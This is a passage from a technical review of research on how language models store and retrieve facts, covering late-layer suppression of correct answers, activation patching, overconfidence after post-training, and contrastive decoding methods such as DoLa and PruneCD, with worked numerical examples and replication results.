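If a model holds an answer only weakly, training should be able to strengthen it without supplying the fact. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of seven to eight billion parameters, rewarding correct short answers written without any reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in this training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, still rose from 30% to 46%. The average relative gain over four sets of questions was about 27%, but accuracy did not improve consistently on SimpleQA, where the models were rarely right to begin with.

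Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before the training. Of the questions that greedy decoding had got wrong, the training corrected about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6% to 13% of those with none. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the answers that the trained models gave on the first try. Some of those hits must be lucky guesses, but luck would not explain why the trained models then gave the right answers immediately. The training seems to have made better use of weak tendencies towards the right answers that the models already had.

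Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that many failures occur at the first token. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens. A random first token made the models less accurate. The correct token led to the right answer about two thirds of the time if the model had ranked that token second to fifth, and less than a third of the time if it had ranked it below 1,000th.

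A first token can reveal a lot about the answer, so these corrections don't prove that the model had stored the fact. To separate recognition from the information in the token itself, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with equally probable wrong ones that suited the same type of answer. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. This is evidence that a model can recognise a fact without being given a list of options or a source text.

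Tests such as completing a passage or choosing from a list measure a model's output, not its internal rating of an answer, and their prompts contain more information than the original question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a suitable prompt would bring out. That could apply to the true answers that a probe ranked first but the model never wrote in 1,000 tries, although the probing study did not test those facts with source passages.

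The tests also seldom include the most important alternative, the wrong answer the model would produce itself. When Sok and colleagues had models try different opening characters without access to the correct answer, accuracy improved very little because the models still ranked their own wrong openings higher. A model can therefore recognise a correct answer when the alternative is an equally probable wrong one, but still not rank it above the wrong answer it would produce.

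## Do later parts of the network override a correct answer?

When a model internally rates an answer correct but writes a wrong one, the correct answer might have ranked highest partway through the network. On this account, the middle layers rank the correct token highest, and a few late components then move another token above it. Removing those components would then restore the correct answer.

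The internal ratings described so far can't show whether later layers override a correct answer. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained reads the hidden state after the model has processed a candidate answer, so a high rating for "Volvo" doesn't mean that "Volvo" was the leading answer at any layer while the model was writing "BMW". To test for an override, researchers have to examine and change the states from which the model generates its answer.

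### How an answer can lead and then lose

Each logit is the sum of the contributions from the network's components, apart from a rescaling step. In this invented example, the contributions of three components determine which of two answers to the question about the Volvo B58 gets the higher logit.

| Component | Adds to "Volvo" | Adds to "BMW" | Total for "Volvo" | Total for "BMW" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
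| Attention head, middle layer | +3.0 | +1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP, middle layer | +1.0 | +1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| MLP, last layer | −0.5 | +2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

After the middle layers, the logit lens would rank "Volvo" first, with a probability of 0.82 if "Volvo" and "BMW" were the only two tokens. The last MLP lowers that probability to 0.27, so the model writes "BMW" when it would otherwise have written "Volvo".

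Suppose instead that the last MLP adds only 0.5 to the logit for "BMW" and still subtracts 0.5 from the logit for "Volvo". The final logits are 3.0 for "BMW" and 3.5 for "Volvo", which gives "Volvo" a probability of 0.62. Removing the MLP would raise this to 0.82, but the model writes "Volvo" either way. The MLP lowers the correct answer's probability in both examples but causes an error only in the first. Late suppression therefore explains an error only if removing the component changes the top answer, not just its probability.

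A lead at a middle layer may also mean less than it seems to, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the last MLP's contribution had come first, the final logits would be the same, but "BMW" would have led throughout and nothing would seem to have been overridden. Order does matter somewhat in a real network, since later components use the output of earlier ones, but a middle-layer lead can still exist only because some terms haven't been added yet.

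### Patching and ablation

Researchers remove a component by ablation, which sets its output to zero or replaces it with its average over many prompts. Using the average disturbs later layers less, because they seldom receive a zero from that component in normal use.

Activation patching instead inserts an activation from a run on a different prompt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and save the activation at one layer and token. They then change a detail of the prompt so that the model's answer changes, and insert the saved activation while the model runs on the changed prompt. If the output moves back towards the original answer, the activation carries information that helps determine which of the two answers the model gives.

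A common measure is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term is the margin by which the original answer's logit exceeds those of its rivals. If the margin is 2 on the original prompt, −1 on the altered one and 0.5 after patching, the restored share is 0.5 and the original answer is again the top answer. With margins of 1, −3 and −1, the share is also 0.5, but a rival is still the top answer. The restored share alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether patching changed the top answer.

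*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) measures how often replacing a language model's internal state changes the move it chooses on a game board. The experiment used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Replacing the state at layer 25 of 28 with the state from the other board in the pair made the model choose that board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when nothing was replaced and 12 when the new state came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect on the model's moves. The late state therefore affects the move, but this is an override only if an earlier layer had favoured a different one.

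Ablation can also fail to reveal a component's role, because other components sometimes compensate when researchers remove it. This is called self-repair. An unchanged answer after ablation is therefore weaker evidence about the component's role than a changed answer.

### Recalled facts against copied ones

Early work on competing components used prompts that contradict what the model has learned. For example, a prompt might falsely state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. The model can recall "Warsaw" or copy "London". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found attention heads that consistently pushed the model towards either the memorised answer or the one in the prompt. Multiplying the output of one "memory head" by −0.7 made the model switch to the capital in the prompt in 86% of the cases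 where it had given the memorised one.

Changing a single head can thus replace the top answer. But multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its contribution instead of removing it. If "Warsaw" leads by 3 and the head supplies 2 of that, removing the head leaves "Warsaw" ahead by 1, while multiplying by −0.7 puts "London" ahead by 0.4. Removing the head would presumably have changed fewer answers. Ortu and colleagues also studied attention heads in this kind of conflict in 2024.

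When a model answers a factual question wrongly, the prompt usually doesn't contain a competing answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined prompts that say a named person "plays the sport of", which the model has to complete from memory. Some attention heads attend to the name and add support for facts about that person. Others attend to the relation and add support for many answers of the right kind, such as a range of sports. Mixed heads do both. The correct answer gets support from all three kinds of head.

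The heads that attend to the name also add facts that don't fit the question, which the paper calls misfiring. A head that misfires on "B58" might raise the score of "BMW". Because BMW is also a manufacturer, heads that respond to the relation would raise its score too. The model could then write "BMW" even if no late component overrode "Volvo".

### A final layer that lowers confidence

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the last layer of several models lowers the probability of correct answers. In their main experiment, they asked GPT-2 small for the capitals of 15 countries in 15 wordings. According to the logit lens, the capital becomes more probable than the country's name near the end of the network, and then its probability falls.

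Lv and colleagues traced the fall to two effects. Most attention heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them add frequent tokens such as "and" and "a" to the residual stream. The last MLP then adds a vector that moves the residual stream towards an average of the tokens, weighted by how often each appears in the training text. They tested this account of the MLP only in the GPT-2 family and call it anecdotal. Undoing both effects raised the average probability of the correct capital in GPT-2 small from 5.53% to 25.93%.

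Training can favour such a mechanism because the average loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each token comes next, so too much confidence raises the loss. Lv and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a guard against overconfidence.

Later parts of the network often leave the top answer unchanged. When the prompt included a worked example, the capital stayed in first place while its probability fell. Earlier researchers had missed the fall because they tracked only the capital's rank. Without an example, GPT-2 tended to continue with a safe, ordinary word such as "not", as in "The capital of France is not", so that word ranked above the capital rather than another city doing so. Adding to the logits of "and" or "not" lowers the probabilities of "Volvo" and "BMW" by the same factor, so it can't change their order.

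Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They decomposed the model's hidden states into features, which are directions that each respond to a recognisable thing, such as a person's name. In late layers, they often found features that become active just before a likely word and lower that word's logit. They suspect that these features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

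Single neurons can have the same effect. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Prediction neurons make certain tokens more likely, and suppression neurons make certain tokens less likely. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) report in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that prediction neurons become common in the second half of the network and that suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. They propose that the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing leftover features that add noise. We can't tell from the number of suppression neurons whether the tokens they suppress are right or wrong.

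Lad and colleagues also deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, although changes to the first layer severely damaged their predictions. This is likely because many parts of the network contribute to the same prediction. If so, a single late component should rarely reverse a settled answer. However, these tests used ordinary text, in which most tokens don't depend on a contested fact.

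### Familiar names and the default to decline

Anthropic's researchers also found a competition between answering and declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no reliable record of him. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default in conversations with users. Features that respond to well-known people switch those features off, so the model can answer "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan.

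The researchers tested this by changing the features' activity. When they activated the familiarity features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened the corresponding features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The same mechanism seems to explain one of the model's errors. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. This changed the top answer from a wrong title to a refusal, but the experiment gives no sign that a correct title had ever been the top answer. It also covers only a few prompts, and the researchers needed unusually strong changes to get clear effects.

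*Do I Know This Entity?* found similar directions for known and unknown names. Steering along them made a model refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. So familiarity can explain why a model guesses when it should decline to answer, which is a different error from choosing "BMW" over "Volvo".

A model may also answer a question that its internal states mark as unanswerable. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. A late component could be blocking the information, but a general tendency to answer would produce the same results.

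### Letter counting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument that later parts of the network override a correct answer, in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts.

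They first trained linear probes to read the count of a given letter from the hidden states, and tested them on words outside the training set. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes were more than 90% accurate on individual tokens in the first layers and more than 80% accurate at the last token of the word. Accuracy was below 80% at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, so some information about the count does not reach that position. Word length may account for part of the probes' accuracy, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

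Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers from each of two models. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's final answer. They counted an increase in this difference as suppression.

| Component | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention heads, last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
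| MLP, last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

They found much the same pattern in models of seven to nine billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions. They conclude that the models compute the right count and that "negative circuits" in the last layers then override it.

The measure can grow even when the correct count loses no probability and was never ahead. For example, if a wrong count rises from 0.40 to 0.49 while the correct one stays at 0.30, the difference grows by 9 percentage points.

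A larger problem is that the models' accuracy is close to the 33% expected by chance, and the Qwen and Gemma models answer "1" to most prompts. An MLP that raises the logit of "1" on every prompt would appear to suppress the correct count when it is 2 or 3 and support it when it is 1. If a model nearly always answers "1", almost all its wrong answers come from words where the count is 2 or 3, so those answers alone can't distinguish a circuit that overrides a correct count from a fixed bias toward "1".

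Fixed preferences of this kind occur. *For What Reason?* (2026) studied sentences in which the correct next word is "able" or "unable", depending on whether "so" or "yet" joins the clauses. Several layers pushed towards "unable" whichever word was correct.

A fixed preference might still hide a good ranking, as the threshold offset did when Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every logic question. If so, removing the late components should raise letter-counting accuracy well above a third. If the remaining logits don't follow the correct count, removal would only replace a constant answer with nearly random ones. The patching experiments don't settle this, because Datta and colleagues used only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct count. On those prompts, one attention head in Qwen's last layer had a restored share of about −10% to −15%, so it weakened a correct preference, but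 the experiments didn't show that it caused an error. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested ways to reduce the errors.

Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the three counts, so a preference for "1" can't explain its result, but selecting only prompts the model got wrong might. Suppose the last layer added a random amount to each of the three logits. Across all prompts, it would help the correct count as often as it hurt it, but among prompts that ended in a wrong answer, it would hurt the correct count on average. To show that the last layer systematically hurts the correct count, researchers would have to include the prompts the model got right.

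### Late layers that correct wrong answers

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found late layers doing the opposite in models that nearly always answered correctly. The study used 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a negation, which reverses the right answer. Both prompts in a pair have the same two candidate answers. At each layer, Deng computed the logit margin between the candidates for each prompt and subtracted one margin from the other:

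difference = margin on prompt A − margin on prompt B

Subtracting one prompt's margin from the other's cancels any fixed preference for one of the candidate words. If a layer adds 2 to the first word's score on both prompts, margins of 1 and −1 become 3 and 1, but their difference stays at 2.

In the middle layers, the difference often favoured the wrong answer. Deng then inserted middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, where they pushed the model towards the wrong token, so the wrong preference was not just an artefact of the logit lens. However, the lens can greatly exaggerate the size of that preference. For Llama, the average was 0.72 with the lens and 0.023 with the insertion test.

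Deng removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers to see whether they were correcting these errors. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, accuracy on the pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. But 11% of answers changed in the third of pairs where the middle layers had most strongly favoured the wrong answer, compared with none in the third where that preference was weakest. On a second task, which asks who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

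Removing late layers therefore changed some top answers from right to wrong. Most of the others did not change, so for most pairs the earlier layers were enough to determine the answer.

The apparent conflict with Datta and colleagues comes partly from the choice of examples. When late layers change which answer ranks first and the correct answer is involved, the correct answer must finish behind if the study includes only wrong final answers, and first if it includes only right ones. Neither set of examples can therefore show whether late layers do more harm than good. To find out, researchers would have to remove the same layers on a mixed set of prompts and count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

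Instruction training made these middle-layer errors larger in Qwen 2.5 models with three billion or more parameters, but slightly smaller in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy stayed at 97% or above, so two models can give the same answers even when their intermediate computations differ.

### Confident errors after post-training

Post-training turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five models before and after post-training on 22,267 trivia questions. They counted an error as confident if the length-normalised probability of the wrong answer was at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of confident right and wrong answers.

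| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of confident answers that were wrong, before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident correct answers increased much less, so high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer is right. The paper's tables are inconsistent on some details. In one, Mistral's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training, while in another it rises on both sets of questions. Confident errors increase steeply in both tables.

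The chat format accounts for only part of the increase. Given the same plain prompts, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the original models. Huang and colleagues also followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had published each stage of its training. It made 63 confident errors at the start and 258 after training on example replies. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised the number to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 852.

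Direct preference optimisation, the method they used for pairs, helps explain the increase. Its loss has the same form as FLORA's, −log σ(m), where m is now a scaled margin between the better and the worse reply. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the margin, even when nothing the model has learned would justify more confidence.

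When Mistral 7B gives a confident wrong answer, the confidence appears late in the network. The margin between the two leading tokens, measured with the logit lens, stays at or below about 0.3 for the first 26 of 32 layers, then rises above 4 in the last 15% of the network. The margin follows almost the same course for confident correct answers, so a late rise can't identify an error.

These measurements also give little support to the idea of an override. If the leading token is never more than 0.3 ahead in the earlier layers, the correct answer had no large lead there for the last layers to reverse. However, the lens might miss a lead that exists in another form, and Huang and colleagues did not remove any late component to test for an override.

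The correct answer usually isn't close behind the chosen one in the model's final output either. On confident errors about obscure subjects, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. On better-known trivia, the median ranks were 6 and 5. When the researchers sampled more answers at a temperature of 0.7, the correct one appeared in only about 6% to 7% of samples.

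Huang and colleagues describe the correct tokens as suppressed, but a token would also rank low if the model had never learned the fact. They cite linear probes as evidence that the hidden states don't retain the correct name, but the probes can't show this because they only predict whether the model's answer is right. From the middle layers onwards, the probes predicted this with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.82, so the hidden states of confidently wrong models still contain some information about correctness.

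The researchers also capped the margin that preference optimisation can reward during training. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. Its accuracy with the cap was 47.6%, the same as after the first pass. The cap therefore kept confidence from growing, but it did not lead the model to give correct answers it had previously missed.

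Without the cap, accuracy fell to 43.8%, so continued training replaced some correct top answers with wrong ones. One could test whether the last layers are responsible by patching late-layer states from the first-pass model into the eighth-pass model on the questions where the answer changed.

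## What does contrastive decoding recover?

Contrastive decoding subtracts earlier or weaker predictions from the final ones and favours the tokens that have gained most. If the last layers of a network push correct answers down, by contrast, an earlier layer might be a better guide than the final output. Each error that contrastive decoding corrects is therefore evidence about how the wrong answer became the most probable.

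### A strong model minus a weak one

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) wanted to make long texts more coherent and less repetitive. They noticed that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic even more than large ones do. A large model's preference for a token is therefore more trustworthy if a small model doesn't share it.

At each position, a strong and a weak model both assign a probability to every token. The method first discards any token whose probability under the strong model is less than a fraction α of the leading token's. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, so if the leading token has a probability of 0.6, the others need at least 0.06. Each remaining token x then gets the score

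score(x) = log p_strong(x) − log p_weak(x)

and the method searches for the text with the highest total score. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the score measures how many times more probable the strong model makes the token.

The method needs the cut-off because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large even when the token makes no sense. In one example, the strong model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the weak one gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is nearly 40,000, far higher than for any sensible token. The cut-off also keeps the method from rejecting obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero, but it is still chosen because the cut-off removes every other token. Removing the cut-off lowered a measure of how closely the output resembles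 human text from 0.92 to 0.01.

The experiments paired OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which is about a hundredth of its size, and the largest GPT-2 with the smallest. Human judges preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the more probable tokens. The experiments did not test factual accuracy, but one illustration involved a fact. The larger model favoured repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but contrastive decoding picked "1961".

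Like the frequency corrections for generation scores, contrastive decoding divides an answer's probability by a base likelihood, but it gets that likelihood from a weaker model instead of a different prompt.

### Subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, replaced the weak model with an earlier layer of the same network, read with the logit lens. Let q_N be the probabilities at the last layer and q_M those at the earlier one. Then

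score(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x) if q_N(x) ≥ α × max q_N, and −∞ otherwise

and softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. DoLa chooses the earlier layer afresh for each token, taking the candidate whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

which is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches log 2 when they have no tokens in common. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one part of the network, such as its upper half, and the researchers choose that part using separate questions.

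Chuang and colleagues based the design on how LLaMA-7B's predictions change across its layers. Its predictions of words such as "was" settled by the middle layers, while those of names and dates kept changing until near the end. For 76% of tokens outside names, the layer whose predictions differed most from the final layer's was the first one, the word embeddings. This was true of only 36% of tokens in names, and for 58% of them the most different layer was the 22nd or later, out of 32. The researchers infer that the upper layers add factual knowledge.

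### A correction and a failure

Chuang and colleagues also use the example of Seattle and Olympia. "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while "Olympia" gains in the upper ones. With invented numbers and a cut-off of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
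| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| Spokane | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.07 |

"Seattle" leads at both layers, so greedy decoding would write it. "Olympia" has become six times as probable, and DoLa writes that instead.

The method fails if the wrong answer's probability grows by a larger factor than the right answer's. For the Volvo B58, suppose "Volvo" rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and "BMW" from 0.05 to 0.60. The ratios are 2 and 12. If these are the only two candidates, DoLa raises the probability of the wrong answer, "BMW", from the last layer's 0.75 to 0.86.

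Both examples follow from one inequality. If a correct token c and a wrong token w survive the cut-off, DoLa ranks c first only when

q_M(w) / q_M(c) > q_N(w) / q_N(c)

The left side is the wrong token's lead at the earlier layer, as a ratio, and the right side is its lead at the end. DoLa can therefore correct an error only where the wrong token's lead has shrunk. For "Seattle" it shrank from 10 to 1.5. For "BMW" it grew from 0.5 to 3, so "Volvo" was ahead at the earlier layer and lost its lead afterwards. Some researchers have proposed this kind of late override, and DoLa cannot repair it. A successful correction shows that the later layers, taken together, raised the correct token's probability relative to the wrong one's. It doesn't rule out all late suppression, because the correct token might have peaked between the two layers and then lost part of its gain.

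The cut-off also limits what DoLa can recover. With α at 0.1, if one token has a probability above about 0.91, the cut-off removes every other token, because the others together have less than a tenth of that probability. If the first tokens of Gemma's "BMW" and "Volvo" are about as probable as the whole answers (0.761 and 0.012), "Volvo" is far below the cut-off of 0.076, and DoLa could not write it whichever layer it used.

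### Results on the first LLaMA models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the four original LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of questions on which the 7B model scored the single right option highest (MC1) from 25.6% to 32.2%. The share of the model's total score that went to the true options (MC2) rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. The gains were smaller on FACTOR, where a model has to choose the one accurate continuation of a passage out of four. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.0% on news for the 7B model, and from 72.2% to 72.4% on Wikipedia for the 65B model.

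The models also wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and a version of GPT-3 trained to grade such answers scored them. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the last two columns below exclude those replies. These columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that every such reply was graded truthful.

| Model | Truthful (%) | With DoLa | "No comment" (%) | With DoLa | Other replies truthful (%) | With DoLa |
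|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4 | 42.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 28 | 42 |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 34 | 48 |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5 | 56.4 | 38.1 | 8.2 | 39 | 53 |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 | 4.8 | 38 | 52 |

The 33B model's overall truthfulness fell because it declined to comment less often. When it did answer, truthfulness rose by about 13 points, much as it did in the other three models, so the original gains extended beyond multiple-choice scoring. In one case, the 33B model changed its date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence from the popular answer, July 4, 1776, to the correct one, August 2.

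Contrasting two separate models worked less well. This method amplifies whatever the strong model does more than the weak one, whether or not that makes its answers more truthful. With LLaMA-7B as the weak model, the 33B model replied "I have no comment" 63% of the time. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model is better at following the prompt, which suggests this reply. On school maths problems, the same kind of contrast cut the 13B model's accuracy from 16.7% to 9.1%.

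### A scoring problem and a failed replication

Half of the largest multiple-choice gain depended on leaving out the final softmax. Chuang and colleagues did this for that test alone, adding up the raw scores of each option's tokens instead. With the softmax, the 7B model's MC2 was 52.2% rather than 63.8%, still well above the 40.6% baseline.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, attribute the difference to a bias towards long options. Raw scores can be positive, so extra tokens can raise an option's total. For example, a true option with ten tokens scoring 0.5 each totals 5, and beats a false option with four tokens scoring 1 each, which totals 4. After a softmax, the scores are logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive, so extra tokens can't raise the total. To test this, the researchers shifted ordinary last-layer logits so that all were positive,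 then added a constant. This raised TruthfulQA scores without using an earlier layer.

They then tested DoLa with the softmax on ten models. For each model, the results below are from the setting with the best MC1, a choice that favours DoLa.

| Model | MC1 (%) | With DoLa | MC2 (%) | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 41 | 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 37 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 43 | 44 |
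| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 49 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 56 | 56 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 63 | 46 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved clearly, and Pythia's FACTOR score fell from 51% to 48%. Even Llama 1 did best without the cut-off. With α at 0.1, its MC1 was 25.5%, no better than without DoLa, whereas the original paper reports 31.9% with the softmax. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how researchers implement the method.

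Later multiple-choice results are mixed, too. *CHAIR* (2025) reports that DoLa lowered MC1 from 41% to 38% in Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 48% to 38% in a Mistral model. MC2 rose by nine points in the Llama model and fell by one in the Mistral model. DoLa changed neither model's score on MMLU. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) report that DoLa raised MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3% for Mistral 7B, where Da Silva and colleagues found no rise. Sakai and colleagues followed DoLa's original evaluation protocol, so the missing softmax may well explain the disagreement. Both teams found no change for Mistral on FACTOR's news passages.

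A similar dispute concerns models that describe images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the benchmark gains to changed decoding behaviour, not to fewer invented objects. It recommends comparing such methods with controls that lack their supposed structure. For DoLa, adding a constant to the logits is such a control.

### Why an early layer may have nothing to subtract

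Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow right and wrong answers through the layers. In most of their models, both stayed improbable until they rose at the same layer. If "Seattle" and "Olympia" each have a probability of 0.00001 at the earlier layer, DoLa subtracts the same amount from both, so their order doesn't change. That would explain the identical scores in several rows of the table.

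In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how uninformative these layers can be. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the earlier layer that DoLa used in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and its maximum for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the layer gave all tokens almost equal probability. On average, its 25 most probable tokens included fewer than one of the full model's top 25.

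PruneCD gets its weak predictions by skipping a few middle layers and running the rest of the network. In the same test, a version with eight layers removed had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. Yu and colleagues chose which layers to skip in the finished method by removing one layer at a time and picking those whose removal most reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA validation questions.

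Other successors change when or where the contrast applies. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which tokens to apply the contrast to. A survey, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), describes a version that contrasts strong and weak choices of experts in mixture-of-experts models, which normally use only some of their components (experts) for each token. Sakai and colleagues select the earlier layer using attention patterns. On the original LLaMA-7B, this gave an MC2 of 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa, but on Mistral every selection method gave 56.3% or 56.4%. They tested only multiple-choice questions and say the next step is to test written answers.

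### Do models write more correct answers?

Yu and colleagues did test written answers. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in per cent:

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.0 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
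| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

DoLa made the model more informative but less truthful. Assuming every uninformative reply was truthful, about 73% of the informative replies were truthful with greedy decoding and about 69% with DoLa. DoLa had the opposite effect on the original LLaMA models. PruneCD reached about 92%, though its layers were chosen using questions from the same benchmark.

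Neither method gained as much as one point on ordinary factual questions. This result is the most relevant to the gap because the model has to write short, definite answers. PruneCD's larger gain on maths also suggests that its benefit isn't specific to stored facts. The early layer's uninformative predictions can't fully explain the small gains, since PruneCD replaced them with informative ones and still raised the TriviaQA score by only half a point.

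*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports a positive result for DoLa, which consistently produced truthful and informative written answers in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, including versions compressed to save memory. But as with Yu and colleagues' results, the test was TruthfulQA, where answering more often can raise a combined score.

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues tested DoLa on confident errors. Llama 3 8B Instruct made 324 of them on 4,422 factual questions. DoLa reduced these to 297, or 8.3% fewer, while keeping 97.1% of the correct answers. None of the four other remedies they tested, including a prompt that encouraged caution and a vote among ten samples, removed a larger share.

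A confident error can drop out of the count without being corrected, if the answer stays wrong but its length-normalised probability falls below the threshold of 0.95. The loss of 2.9% of correct answers may even outweigh the benefit, since it amounts to more than 27 answers if the model originally got more than about 930 questions right, roughly a fifth of the set.

Huang and colleagues attribute the small effect to the late growth of the wrong answer's lead, as in the "BMW" example. The cut-off could also contribute, because DoLa with the usual α can't replace a wrong token whose probability is above 0.91, whatever the earlier layers contain. An answer that averages 0.95 can still have a less certain first token, so DoLa might correct some of these errors, but probably not many.

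### Frequency or late facts?

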